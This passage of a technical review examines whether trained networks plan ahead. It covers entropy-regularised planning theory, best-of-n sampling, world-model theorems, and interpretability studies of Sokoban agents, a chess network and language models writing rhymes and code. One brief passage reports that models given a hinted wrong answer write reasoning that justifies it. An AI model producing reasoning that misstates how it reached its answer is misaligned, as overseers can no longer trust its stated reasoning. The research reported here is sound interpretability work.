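For responses of up to 100 tokens and logits that are never off by more than 0.01, the divergence is at most 2 nats (a nat is the unit of information when logarithms are natural). This guarantee is weak, and the largest error might occur in a context that almost never comes up. The paper also shows that some Transformer, the standard design for language models, can make the error as small as desired, but its internal lists of numbers must grow with the vocabulary. This result doesn't establish whether training would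 find that network.

Their experiments used Transformers small enough to check against every possible sequence. One setting had 8 tokens and sequences of length 4, giving 4,096 sequences, and the other had 4 tokens and length 8, giving 65,536. The networks had 3,633 or 76,609 parameters. Next-word and whole-response models reached the same loss, and their loss curves stayed close throughout training. The next-word model's logits also approached those that the theory predicts from the whole-response model, except when nearly all the probability lay on a single sequence. In that case the two distributions still agreed, but the logits differed because very different logits can all give a probability close to 1. The larger network had more parameters than there were sequences, so it could have memorised the answers instead of working them out.

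The lay summary of *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* describes a model that predicts the next word perfectly as acting "as if it had planned out its entire response in advance". Such a model need not actually plan, because the correspondence covers every next-word model, including ones that plainly don't plan. For example, a model might choose each word by looking only at the word before it. Subtracting the soft value of the next context from each of its logits still gives rewards for which it is the ideal soft planner. Researchers therefore need causal interventions, such as those of Hanna and Ameisen or Bush and colleagues, to distinguish networks that plan from networks that don't.

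For some rewards, no efficient network could compute the right logits. *Autoregressive Modeling with Lookahead Attention* (2023) cites earlier work on artificial languages in which scoring a complete text is quick, but even approximating the probability of the next word is NP-hard. Under standard assumptions, a model of such a language needs either time or storage that grows faster than any polynomial. Greedy planning over whole texts is no easier in general. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) explains that finding the most probable complete text can be hard even for a model that computes each next-word probability quickly.

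### How randomness can make planning cheaper

A planner can estimate the soft value without visiting every future, even though the value depends on all of them. Suppose a situation has a million possible futures, and all but one have zero reward. A greedy planner has to find that one. For a soft planner, it contributes as much as all the others combined only if its reward is at least about 14 times the temperature, since log(1,000,000) is about 13.8. If the reward is well below that, a small random sample of futures gives nearly the right answer, whether or not the sample includes the rewarding one. Raising the temperature therefore reduces the need to find rare, excellent futures.

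Grill, Domingues and colleagues (2026), in *Planning in entropy-regularized Markov decision processes and games*, turn this idea into a guarantee. They count how many simulator calls a planner needs to estimate a situation's value to within an error of ε. Without an entropy bonus, they know of no method that guarantees this number grows only polynomially as ε shrinks. With the bonus, their algorithm needs on the order of 1/ε⁴ calls, so halving the error takes about 16 times as many. As the bonus grows very large, the best policy approaches a fixed random one. The planner can then play out random futures and average the results, and halving the error takes only four times as many calls.

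The algorithm needs less computation because the log-sum-exp is smooth, so near any point it is almost a straight line. A maximum has a sharp bend where one option overtakes another, so a planner has to estimate close options precisely. The algorithm first makes a rough estimate of each action's value, which takes little computation. It then draws one action from the softmax of those estimates and explores further only along that action.

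This advantage depends on a strong entropy bonus. The shortcut applies only when the required error is below a threshold proportional to the weight of the bonus. With four actions, rewards between 0 and 1, and later rewards discounted by 1% per step, the threshold is about 0.00125 for a weight of 1 and a hundred times smaller for a weight of 0.01. Above the threshold, the algorithm branches over all the actions, much like the older methods. The guarantee is for a planner that uses a simulator, and a trained network may not use anything like this algorithm.

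### Temperature as the price of thinking

Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, go further and treat randomness as a sign of limited thinking. Their agent starts with a default distribution p₀ over its options and can move away from it at a price. It maximises

average reward − T · KL(p ‖ p₀)

and the best choice is to give each option a probability proportional to p₀ · exp(reward / T). This is the soft-optimal policy again, with a default distribution added. The temperature is now the price of one nat of information processing. When information is free, the agent always picks the best option, and when the price is very high, it sticks to its default.

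In the game with A and B, suppose the default policy plays all four complete games equally often. The soft-optimal policy differs from this default by 0.31 nats at a temperature of 1 and by 0.05 nats at a temperature of 3. On Ortega and Braun's account, the more random policy takes about a sixth as much information processing.

They motivate this with an urn of numbered balls. The agent draws balls at random, remembers the highest number so far and stops when its resources run out. More draws make a high number more likely, but each extra draw adds less than the one before. In their example, the balls are numbered from 1 to 10, each draw costs 0.02, and it is best to stop after about 35 draws. The agent's choice looks random to an observer, although the agent follows a fixed rule and searches for a limited time.

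Ortega and Braun conclude that the inverse of the temperature acts like the number of draws, but their theorem supports this only loosely. It guarantees that the softmax closely matches the distribution of the best draw when the number of draws is large, where both distributions put almost all their probability on the best option. At intermediate numbers of draws, where a mild agent would operate, the two can differ.

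Best-of-n sampling applies the urn to language models by drawing n complete answers from a reference model and returning the one that a reward model rates highest. In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2024), Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues prove that the KL divergence of the resulting policy from the reference model is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which earlier papers had treated as the exact value. They also prove that the chosen answer beats a single ordinary draw at most n/(n + 1) of the time.

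| Answers drawn (n) | KL divergence, at most (nats) | Win rate, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98% |
| 1,024 | 5.93 | 99.9% |

The formula is nearly exact when every possible answer is improbable, as with long texts. It can greatly overestimate the divergence when there are few possible answers. If a model gives one of two answers with equal probability, the divergence cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, however many answers the program draws.

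Sixteen drafts thus bring most of the possible gain in win rate, and each further nat of divergence takes nearly three times as many drafts. The reference model doesn't need to look further ahead than before, because all the extra selection happens after the drafts are complete. This is the best case for linking mild outputs to limited search, because a small amount of search can produce a modest improvement over a trusted source, which is also what a quantilizer aims for.

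### Why a mild output can still come from a thorough search

In Ortega and Braun's urn, the limited search causes the randomness. But a thorough search can also end in a random choice, so randomness doesn't imply a limited search. In the game with A and B, solving the soft Bellman equation at either temperature means looking up four rewards, taking their exponentials and adding them. The policy at a temperature of 3 uses fewer nats but takes exactly as much arithmetic. Ortega and Braun solve longer sequences of choices with a backward recursion of this kind, and they leave the link between nats and real computing time or memory to future work.

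Training also doesn't apply the penalty on computation in their theory. KL penalties and entropy bonuses depend only on the output distribution, not on how much computation produced the logits.

Best-of-n sampling shows that different computations can produce the same outputs. Developers sometimes train a model to imitate the answers that best-of-n selects, so that it can produce similar answers in a single attempt. A perfect imitation would have the same output distribution as the original procedure, whose search can be measured by counting drafts. But the new model has to choose its first word without seeing any finished drafts. To get the probabilities right, it has to estimate which openings tend to lead to highly rated answers. It might do this by planning ahead or by recognising familiar patterns, and the KL divergence would be the same in both cases.

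Even a high-temperature policy has to take disastrous outcomes into account. If the reward of 0 after A were −100 instead, the soft-optimal policy at a temperature of 3 would almost never choose that continuation. A network that matched this policy would have to distinguish very sharply between the two continuations of A, however random its other choices were.

### What a competent agent must know

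A random policy may still need to know how its world works, even if it can search less. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of long goals must contain a world model, meaning enough information to predict the likely results of each action. The proof is a method for extracting that information by asking the agent questions.

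A door opens with some unknown probability each time an agent pushes it. A researcher lets the agent either press a left button and then aim for the door to open at most k times in n pushes, or press a right button and aim for more than k. A competent agent presses the button for the more likely outcome. The researcher repeats the question for different values of k and notes where the agent switches buttons. If it switches at around k = 30 when n = 100, the door opens about 30% of the time.

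The precision of the method depends on the agent's failure rate δ. An agent with failure rate δ achieves every goal at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would. For goals with up to n steps and a true probability P, the error in the extracted probability is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

A failure rate of 75% doubles this bound compared with a perfect agent, and making the goals about four times as long cancels the increase. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that optimizes only for the immediate result of its next action needs no world model.

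Their theorem assumes a deterministic policy, so it doesn't cover an agent that draws its actions at random. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends it to stochastic policies, with a looser bound and only for failure rates below one half. For a true probability of 0.5 and goals of up to 201 steps, the two bounds are:

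| Failure rate | Deterministic policy | Stochastic policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.073 |
| 0.2 | 0.056 | 0.087 |
| 0.4 | 0.065 | 0.117 |
| 0.49 | 0.070 | 0.176 |
| 0.9 | 0.158 | no bound |

The limit is one half because an agent that chooses between the two buttons by coin flip gets at least half the best possible success rate on every such question, and its choices contain no information about the door.

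Randomness can sometimes substitute for knowledge. Cifuentes describes a small world in which two places look identical but require different actions to move on. An agent without memory that always takes the same action in both stays stuck forever, while one that acts at random eventually gets through. Similarly, a fast randomised test for prime numbers relies on simple facts, while the first efficient deterministic test needed deeper theory. But acting at random works in the small world only because every action can be undone and there is no deadline. In Sokoban, the same strategy would soon push a box into a corner, where it can't be moved out.

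Both theorems also assume that the agent can always return to any situation. As Richens and colleagues point out, the theorems prove only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. In one of Cifuentes's proofs, an ideal agent reasons only about its first action and acts at random after that.

Cifuentes's extraction method depends only on which button the agent is more likely to press, not on how much more likely. Raising the temperature of a trained network doesn't change which button that is. The agent will fail more often, so the guarantee weakens and eventually disappears, but a researcher who can read the probabilities would still extract exactly the same world model.

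## Do game-playing networks trained on random moves still plan?

Game-playing networks trained on random moves can still plan, at least in Sokoban and chess. Researchers have found working plans inside networks that learned Sokoban by drawing their own moves at random, and look-ahead inside a chess network that learned from games with some random moves. The randomness could have changed the planning, but these experiments can't show whether it did because they don't compare networks trained with different amounts of randomness.

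### A Sokoban agent that learned from random draws

Bush and colleagues studied a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC) agent, which uses a network design that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. The network is recurrent, meaning it carries activations from one move to the next. Each of its three layers stores 32 numbers for every square of the 8-by-8 board. Before each move, the network runs through all three layers three times.

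During training, the agent chose its moves by random sampling. It received a reward of 10 for solving a level, while the entropy bonus for a completely random choice among the five actions (four directions and staying put) would have been about 0.016 per step. After 250 million training steps, the agent solved 97.3% of new levels when it always took its most probable move. Bush and colleagues analysed it without random sampling, so randomness could have affected their findings only through its effect on the weights.

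Bush and colleagues' probes suggest that the agent stores its plan as a map. A small probe reads the 32 numbers for one square and predicts the direction in which a box will next leave that square, if one ever does. Another predicts the direction from which the agent will next step onto it. Both did far better than probes given only the board. Bush and colleagues also tried to predict the agent's moves one to ten steps ahead. These probes did only slightly better than probes given the board alone, although they had 64 times as many parameters.

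A map that attaches directions to squares suits an agent that moves at random, because the directions still apply after a random move wastes a step, when a numbered list of moves would be out of date. But randomness may not be the reason for the map. The network processes the board square by square, which would favour a map even if the agent had never made a random move.

Bush and colleagues then tracked how the plan developed. Routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time, which they compare to a parallel search from both ends. In some levels the first route was blocked and a longer one replaced it. The resemblance to search rests on selected examples. They also made the agent stand still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra runs through its layers. On average over 1,000 levels, this made the decoded plan a better prediction of what the agent went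 on to do.

To test whether the agent uses the plan, they built levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally takes the short route. They changed its activations to mark the short route as unused and to point the first step towards the long one, then checked whether the agent solved the level the long way. As a control, they made changes of similar size with randomly generated probes. The success rates at the third layer were:

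| Route changed | Trained probes | Random probes |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own path | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| The path of a box | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The result for boxes is more convincing than the one for the agent's path, because random changes to the agent's path had very uneven effects, with a standard deviation of 38 percentage points across the five random probes.

In another set of levels, one box is next to a target at the mouth of a corridor, and a second box is at the far end. Pushing the first box onto its target blocks the corridor and makes the level unsolvable. The agent failed all 200 levels when it had to move immediately, but solved the vast majority after standing still for a few steps. Bush and colleagues got a similar improvement without the wait by writing part of the right plan, such as a step into the corridor, into the agent's activations. This is good evidence that waiting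 helps because the agent uses the time to work on its plan.

### Walking in circles to gain time

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own DRC agent with the same learning algorithm and entropy weight. A probe on its activations predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. Making the agent stand still for six steps at the start raised the share of levels it solved by 4.7%. In the levels it could solve only with this extra time, the agent pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't have that time.

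Even when it isn't made to wait, the agent sometimes walks in a small circle without touching a box, although it loses 0.1 points with each step. An agent that draws its moves at random could do this by accident, so Taufeeque and colleagues looked for signs that the circles served a purpose. The probe's F1 score was 51% at the start of a circle and 68% at comparable moments elsewhere, which suggests that the agent circles when its plan is poor. The F1 score then rose by 0.96 percentage points per step during circles, compared with 0.60 at other times. Making the agent stand still for six steps at the start removed about three quarters of the early circles. Some of the remaining circles may well be accidents.

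They also retrained the agent with an extra action that did nothing but carried a penalty of between 0.05 and 0.1 points. The smaller the penalty, the more the agents waited instead of circling.

Most networks gain nothing by planning less, but this agent loses reward when it circles to plan. If random moves made long plans less valuable, training could teach it to circle less. The effect might be small, though, because the total time retrained agents spent circling or waiting stayed about the same even when the penalty for waiting was halved.

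### How the network settles on one route

A probe can show that a plan exists without showing how the network makes it. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) traces much of that process through the weights of a DRC agent. The network has 96 channels, each holding one number per square, and 59 of them store parts of future routes. In a channel for pushing boxes right, for example, a high number on a square means that a box there will go right. Erasing what these 59 channels had stored from earlier steps cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 cut it by 10.5%.

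The network builds a route in stages:

1. The squares next to boxes and targets receive high values in the channels for suitable directions.
2. Other weights extend each route by a few squares at a time, forward from the box and backward from the target. Straight extensions are stronger than turns, so a route turns mainly when it can't go straight on.
3. Walls produce negative values, which spread back along a blocked route and erase it until another route can grow.
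4. Where two routes for a box conflict, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested the third stage in a level where the network first runs into a wall and then finds a way around it. When they forced the values at the wall to be positive, the plan went through it.

The fourth stage is the most relevant to randomness. In one level, a box could reach its target equally well by going right and then down or down and then right. Both routes were active at first, but the slightly stronger one shut the other off within two steps. When Taufeeque and colleagues removed the weights that connect the two directions, both routes stayed active.

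An ideal policy with an entropy bonus would let the sampler choose between equally good routes, but this network selects one internally. A random draw can still make the agent deviate from that route, but the draw doesn't choose between two complete plans. This isn't surprising with such a small entropy bonus. A larger bonus might weaken the suppression of the other route and keep both available for longer.

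The findings also bear on whether the network searches. In their 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues tentatively concluded that the network does not generate several plans and pick the one with the highest value, partly because they couldn't find a value for each plan. The later work does show routes competing. Shorter routes usually win because they connect the box to the target first, not because a route's strength reflects its length. This competition still meets Bush and colleagues' requirement that a planner evaluate its plans, since blocked routes lose, but it is much simpler than adding up the reward along each route.

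The main mechanisms also appeared in four more networks that Taufeeque and colleagues trained from different random starting weights, so the mechanisms are unlikely to be specific to one training run.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

The training games of Leela Chess Zero, the strongest chess engine based on a neural network, include randomness in both the search and the choice of move. Before each move, a program searches a tree of possible continuations. The network guides this search by assigning probabilities to moves and estimating who will win from each position. The search visits promising moves more often, and the network is then trained to match its probabilities to each move's share of the visits. The program adds some noise to the probabilities at the root of the tree. It then picks a move at random in proportion to the visits, with a temperature that falls over the first moves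 so that the openings vary.

These draws affect which positions the network learns from, but have little effect on which move it learns to prefer in a given position. The visit counts come from a search that concentrates on strong moves for both sides, so they don't prepare the network for a player who often makes mistakes. In this respect, Leela's training is closer to Q-learning on the cliff than to SARSA. It also resembles teacher forcing, because the Leela network that researchers have studied was trained on an earlier model's searches. Leela therefore provides weaker evidence than the Sokoban agents about how random moves affect planning.

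In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied Leela's network without its search program. They read its move probabilities directly instead of sampling moves. They used 22,500 puzzles that Leela solves and a weaker network does not, because rules of thumb are least likely to be enough in these positions.

The network keeps separate activations for each square of the board. Jenner and colleagues replaced the activations of one square at a time with those from a slightly altered position. Replacing those of the square where the third move (the player's next move after the opponent's reply) would land had an unusually large effect. At layer 10, the average effect would lower a 50% probability of the correct first move to 13%. No other square had nearly as large an effect, except the landing square of the first move and the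 altered square itself.

They also found a component that copies information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Setting a single number in this component to zero would have lowered a probability of 50% to 18% or less in more than a tenth of the puzzles. A probe predicted the third move with 92% accuracy, against 15% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network.

Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play in each puzzle, so they did not show that Leela compares alternatives. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found evidence that Leela considers several lines and can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. How far it looks depends heavily on the position, so measurements on tactical puzzles may be a poor guide to how much it looks ahead in quieter positions.

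### When the output ignores the look-ahead

Look-ahead inside the network doesn't always determine the move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, applied Leela's output stage to the activations after each layer. This gives the move probabilities that the network would output if the later layers added nothing. They found thousands of puzzles where the winning move had the highest probability at an intermediate layer but not in the final output. Nearly half of these puzzles end in checkmate.

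Sandmann and colleagues repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on 8,648 such puzzles and found the same pattern of look-ahead, with somewhat smaller effects. The winning line involved a sacrifice in 87% of the puzzles, and in 68% the network chose a quiet move instead. The late layers gave more weight to safety, such as reducing the opponent's threats. When Sandmann and colleagues shifted the activations to reduce that weight, the network found the winning move in 71.7% of the puzzles.

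The random moves in Leela's training games don't seem to explain this caution, even though a sacrifice often needs an exact follow-up and a player who sometimes slips has a reason to avoid it. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the training search on these puzzles, it gave an average of 93.1% of its visits to the winning move, so the network would have learned to play the sacrifice if these positions had come up in training. They suggest that the network learned a general preference for safe moves, which works in most positions, and applied it to rare ones where it fails.

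So a cautious move from Leela is poor evidence that the network failed to find the sharper one. The spread of its move probabilities is also a poor guide to its computation, because typical entropy hardly changes from layer to layer while the preferred move gets much better. Always choosing the move with the highest probability gives a rating of 609 after the first layer and 2268 at the final output.

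The same final output is rated only 1367 when moves are sampled at a temperature of 1. The two ratings come from different sets of games, so the gap is approximate, but a gap of 900 points would normally mean that the weaker side scores less than 1%. The look-ahead in a given position is the same in both cases.

### How random was the training?

The Sokoban agents are the best evidence that planning can develop under random draws, but their moves may not have stayed very random for long. A typical training level takes about 30 steps. If each step carried a 1% chance of a fatal slip, the agent would ruin about a quarter of its levels. It can avoid this by learning large gaps between its logits before any push it can't undo. Both groups penalised large logits slightly, but Taufeeque and colleagues believe the penalties in their training had essentially no effect. By the end of training, the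 agents may have taken their top move nearly every time in the positions where planning matters most.

Bush and colleagues examined their agent after every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. The plan representations largely formed in this period, and the better the probes could read them, the more the agent gained from extra thinking time. Agents usually choose more randomly early in training than later, so the planning probably developed while the agent's moves still varied a good deal. Measuring the entropy of its move choices directly at the same checkpoints would make this argument much stronger.

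None of this tests fixed action noise, because the Sokoban agents could make their moves more predictable by changing their logits, and the game always carried out the sampled move.

The experiments also can't show how often training on random moves prevents planning, because of how their subjects were chosen. Researchers picked the DRC design because it already behaved like a planner, and Jenner and colleagues selected puzzles where Leela was especially likely to look ahead. Researchers would have had less reason to study a network in which randomness had stopped planning from developing.

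## Do language models settle on a plan before the words are drawn?

Some language models choose a later word before they write the words that lead up to it. Others do the same task without planning, and a single model may plan for one piece of code but not the next. Even a model that plans may have more than one option, and the random draw of words can then determine which one it writes.

### A rhyme that comes before its line

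In 2025, researchers at Anthropic looked inside the company's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku while it wrote rhyming couplets. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". When it always chose the most probable next token, it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers expected the model to improvise, writing most of the line before choosing a word that rhymed and made sense.

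The researchers found something that looked more like a plan. They tracked the model's features, which are patterns of activation that a helper network picks out and that usually match a recognisable concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were both active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The "rabbit" features also promoted words that introduce a comparison, such as "like".

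The researchers then changed the features at the line break. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model ended its line with "habit" and changed the words leading up to it. They also inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, and in 70% of cases the new line ended with the inserted word. For example, after "The silver moon casts its gentle light", the model normally wrote a line ending in "night". With "green" inserted, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". In the carrot couplet, the change worked only at the line break and failed at the other positions the researchers tried.

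Suppressing "rabbit" gives stronger evidence of planning than inserting "green", because it removes something the model had produced by itself. Inserting "green" shows only that the model can write towards a word, not that it usually does. The researchers found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, the helper network may have missed the plan, or there may have been none.

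Temperature has no effect on what the model has prepared at the line break. But both "rabbit" and "habit" are active at that point, so the words sampled afterward could still affect which one the model uses. A first word that suits "habit" better, for example, might lead the model to end the line with it. In the Sokoban network that Taufeeque and colleagues studied, by contrast, the stronger of two routes shut the other off before the agent moved far.

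### Planning for the word "an"

Hanna and Ameisen looked for planning in five open Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They began with the choice between "a" and "an" before a noun such as "accountant". All five models wrote "a" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it. Only the largest did as well with "an", and the two smallest wrote "a" every time.

The smaller models could often work out the answer but didn't use it to choose the word before it. Given "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", some of them continued with "are 1 dog", which has the right number but the wrong verb.

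Hanna and Ameisen then changed the features for the planned noun. When a model had correctly written "an", setting these features to zero made that word less likely. Multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely when a model had failed to write it, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Neither change had much effect on sentences that needed "a". The plan therefore seems to matter mainly when the model has to depart from its default, "a".

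The "accountant" feature raises the score of "an" mostly through other features, including ones that promote "an". Hanna and Ameisen tested whether it might instead raise the score directly, because the two words often appear together. When they held all the other features fixed, leaving only the direct effect, the increase was much smaller.

The same models planned much less when they wrote couplets. The largest produced a full rhyme for about 60% of 985 first lines, again with greedy decoding. It showed little sign of a plan when it began the second line. Near the end of that line, features that mark the end of a line of poetry became active, and the network copied the rhyme sound from the first line.

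When Hanna and Ameisen replaced the rhyme sound at the end of the first line with another, the largest model switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. So the stored sound affects a word several steps later. To test whether it also shapes the words in between, they took the line the model wrote under the new rhyme, cut off its last word, and had the altered model finish it. The model was no more likely to produce the new rhyme after these words than after the ones it had originally written, so by their definition it showed forward planning but not backward planning.

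There were a few exceptions. In some couplets, a feature for "night" became active a little early and seemed to set up the phrase "in the night". When Hanna and Ameisen used such features to steer the models in ordinary prose, the larger models more often adapted the words before the target. They suggest that backward planning is hard to learn because each task needs its own way of preparing for the target, so a model learns it only after it has used up easier ways of reducing its loss.

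### Stored at the line break, but rarely used there

A language model can look back at any earlier word. To rhyme with "fright", it could ignore the rhyme until the end of the line and then look back at "fright". *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) tested whether models do this or prepare the rhyme at the line break.

Researchers studied 14 open models from three families, the largest with 70 billion parameters. A probe could predict the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break, most clearly in the largest models of each family. On ordinary text, a probe for the word eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies, so the models do something different when a rhyme is due.

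Ma and Rui then replaced the activations at a single position with those from a poem that called for a different rhyme, and checked which rhyme came out. When they replaced every layer at once, the new rhyme appeared in these shares of the lines:

| Model | Replaced at the rhyme word | Replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
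| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B uses the rhyme information at the line break. The probe also detects this information there in the other models, but they take the rhyme from the first line's last word.

In Gemma-3-27B, information about the rhyme moves from the rhyme word to the line break about halfway through the network's 62 layers. Replacing the rhyme word's activations changes the rhyme in the early layers but stops working around layer 30, where replacing those at the line break begins to work. Five attention heads, components that copy information from one position to another, do most of the copying. When Ma and Rui changed only what these five heads passed from the rhyme word to the line break, the new rhyme appeared in 57% of lines, compared with 63% when they replaced everything at the best single layer.

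This experiment used 20 random draws for each of five pairs of poems. The information at the line break therefore still controlled the ending even though the sampler was picking the words before it. But the prompts already contained the start of the second line, such as "and hoped that", so only a few words were left to draw. The experiment also can't show whether Gemma builds a whole line around its rhyme, as Haiku does, and a rhyme sound copied to the line break is less of a plan than a particular word would be.

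*What's the plan?* (2026) steered models differently, by adding a fixed change to their activations. By Ma and Rui's account, it also found that most open models of up to 30 billion parameters depend on the rhyme word rather than the line break.

### Planning and improvising in code

In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025), Nainani, Watts and colleagues gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, which is much smaller than Gemma-3-27B. Gemma-2-2B answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", which rhymes about as well as Haiku's line. But the features for "habit" affected the output only when the model reached the last word.

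Their test for planning has two parts. First, a feature must promote a token that comes later in the output. Second, suppressing the feature must remove that later token altogether, and must also change the next token and at least one token between the two.

They applied this test to the first 60 short programming tasks that the model solved. The model planned in 13 of them and improvised in 11. The method classified the remaining 36 as neither, often because the later token was already in the prompt or because suppressing the feature turned the output into nonsense.

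In one task, the model had to write Python code that sorts pairs by their second element. Python counts from zero, so the code needs the index 1 near the end of the line. A feature for "1" was already active when the model was choosing the comma after the name of the list. When Nainani and colleagues suppressed that feature, the model closed the bracket instead and left out the sorting rule.

They also tested the base model, which had not gone through instruction tuning (further training that teaches a model to follow requests). It solved all 11 tasks where the tuned model improvised, but only 7 of the 13 where the tuned model planned. In one failure, the base model had two plans for the same formula. One led to the correct "2" and the other to a minus sign and a wrong answer. When the researchers suppressed the minus sign, the base model wrote the correct formula.

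Nainani and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning makes a model better at choosing between plans that the base model can already form. The case of the two formulas supports this well, but the pass rates are weaker evidence because the planning tasks may have been harder and there were only 24 tasks in all.

### Why the findings differ

Model size explains part of the disagreement. Within the Qwen-3 family, larger models plan more, and among the Gemma-3 models only the largest uses the line break. But size doesn't explain all of it, since Llama-3.1-70B has more than twice as many parameters as Gemma-3-27B and shows no such effect. Ma and Rui don't know whether the network's design or its training is responsible for the difference.

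Whether a model learns to plan depends on the task, because training favors planning only where it improves prediction. Choosing the wrong article is a common and serious error in next-word prediction, and a model can avoid it by planning the noun just one word ahead. Couplets are rarer, and a model can usually still complete the rhyme by choosing a word late in the line. Hanna and Ameisen therefore think that models learn to plan for one common task at a time instead of acquiring a general ability.

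Whether a language model plans can depend on how planning is defined. Llama-3.1-70B plans its rhyme at the line break if a successful probe counts as planning, but not if the information has to affect the output. *Parascopes* (Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues, 2025) uses the first, looser definition.

One experiment used a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, writing at a temperature of 0.3. The researchers took the model's activations at the break between two paragraphs, pasted them into a copy of the model with an otherwise blank prompt, and let the copy write. On a similarity scale where identical texts score 1, the copy's paragraphs scored 0.43 against the originals, compared with 0.20 when nothing was pasted in. Giving the blank copy the first five tokens of the original paragraph instead raised the score to 0.50, so the activations helped slightly less than five tokens of text. A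 trained decoder scored 0.55.

When the original model rewrote the paragraph from the full text, the score was 0.82. So at least at this low temperature, the context determined most of the content, whatever the sampler drew. This could happen without the model planning the paragraph, if the prompt leaves few sensible options.

In a second model, Gemma-2-9B, Pochinkov and colleagues looked for the next paragraph's topic at the tokens around the paragraph break. The similarity was 0.12 before the break and 0.48 at the break. The model seems to prepare a new paragraph only at the break, even though both topics are in the prompt.

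*What's the plan?* points to a different sign of planning. When a prompt hints at a wrong answer, models often write a chain of reasoning that justifies it, so the answer must have influenced the model before it wrote the reasoning. This is plausible, but the hint is in the prompt throughout, so it could steer each step towards the answer without the model representing that answer as a goal.

### Do models keep their alternatives open?

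A model that has found two good ways to continue could drop one, or keep both until the next word is drawn at random. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, 2025) tests this with a puzzle. The model sees a shuffled list of connections between numbered points, such as "19 23, 13 2, 11 8", and has to write a path from point 1 to point 2. Each puzzle has two correct paths and a decoy, which share no intermediate points.

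The researchers trained small models on these puzzles and looked only at the ones they solved. A second network compressed the activations from the prompt into a short code, and others did the same for the correct path that the model did not write and for the decoy. The researchers then calculated the mutual information between the codes, meaning how much knowing one reduces the uncertainty about the other. They divided the result for the unused correct path by the result for the decoy:

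| Training | Points on the path | Unused path relative to decoy | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts one token at a time | 4 | 7.60 | 92% |
| Predicts one token at a time | 6 | 1.45 | 60% |
| Predicts several tokens at once | 4 | 6.29 | 88% |
| Predicts several tokens at once | 6 | 1.82 | 85% |

A ratio above 1 means the activations hold more information about the unused correct path than about the decoy. All four ratios are above 1, though the two for long paths are much smaller.

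Next-word training pushes a network to find both paths. If the training examples use each about equally often, the best prediction for the first step gives each a probability of about 50%, and the network can't produce these probabilities without identifying both paths. The sampler then picks a path by drawing its first point.

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues did not change the activations, however, so the network may hold information about the second path without using it. It may have marked both paths while checking which points connect to the goal, without comparing them as options. The ratio also depends on how much the activations reveal about the decoy, so its fall from 7.60 to 1.45 doesn't mean that the activations held only a fifth as much information about the unused path in the long puzzles.

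The same experiments suggest that these models encode information about tokens further ahead when the task requires it. On the short paths, the activations from the prompt held more information about the second intermediate point than about the first. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues compare this to a person solving the puzzle backwards from the goal. In sentences from an artificial grammar, where most rules are local, the information fell to about a fifth of its initial value after ten tokens.

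### An object that the model never chose

Sometimes a model appears to have made a choice in advance when it has made none. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) illustrates this with twenty questions, in which a person asks a model to think of an object and then tries to guess it with yes-or-no questions. A human player would pick an object and stick to it. Shanahan and colleagues argue that the model just gives answers that fit its earlier ones, and that each answer narrows the range of objects still possible.

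One proposed check uses a guessing game in which the model is asked to think of an object and answer questions about it. The person gives up and asks what the object was, and the model names one. The person then regenerates that reply from the same conversation. Sometimes the model names a different object that fits all the earlier answers equally well.

If a language model gives different replies to the same text, that is a strong argument that it hadn't settled on one before the words were drawn, because the network is deterministic. Suppose the model outputs "a teapot" the first time and "a candle" the second. The activations were the same in both runs until the sampler drew different words, so they can't have singled out the teapot before then.

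Getting the same object every time would prove much less than getting different ones. Greedy decoding would produce the same object on every run, even if the model had never settled on one. The earlier answers might also leave only one obvious candidate, or a fine-tuned model might tend to name a particular object, just as such models tend to repeat certain phrases. To show an early choice, a researcher would have to find the object in the activations at the start of the game and show that replacing it changes the later answers.

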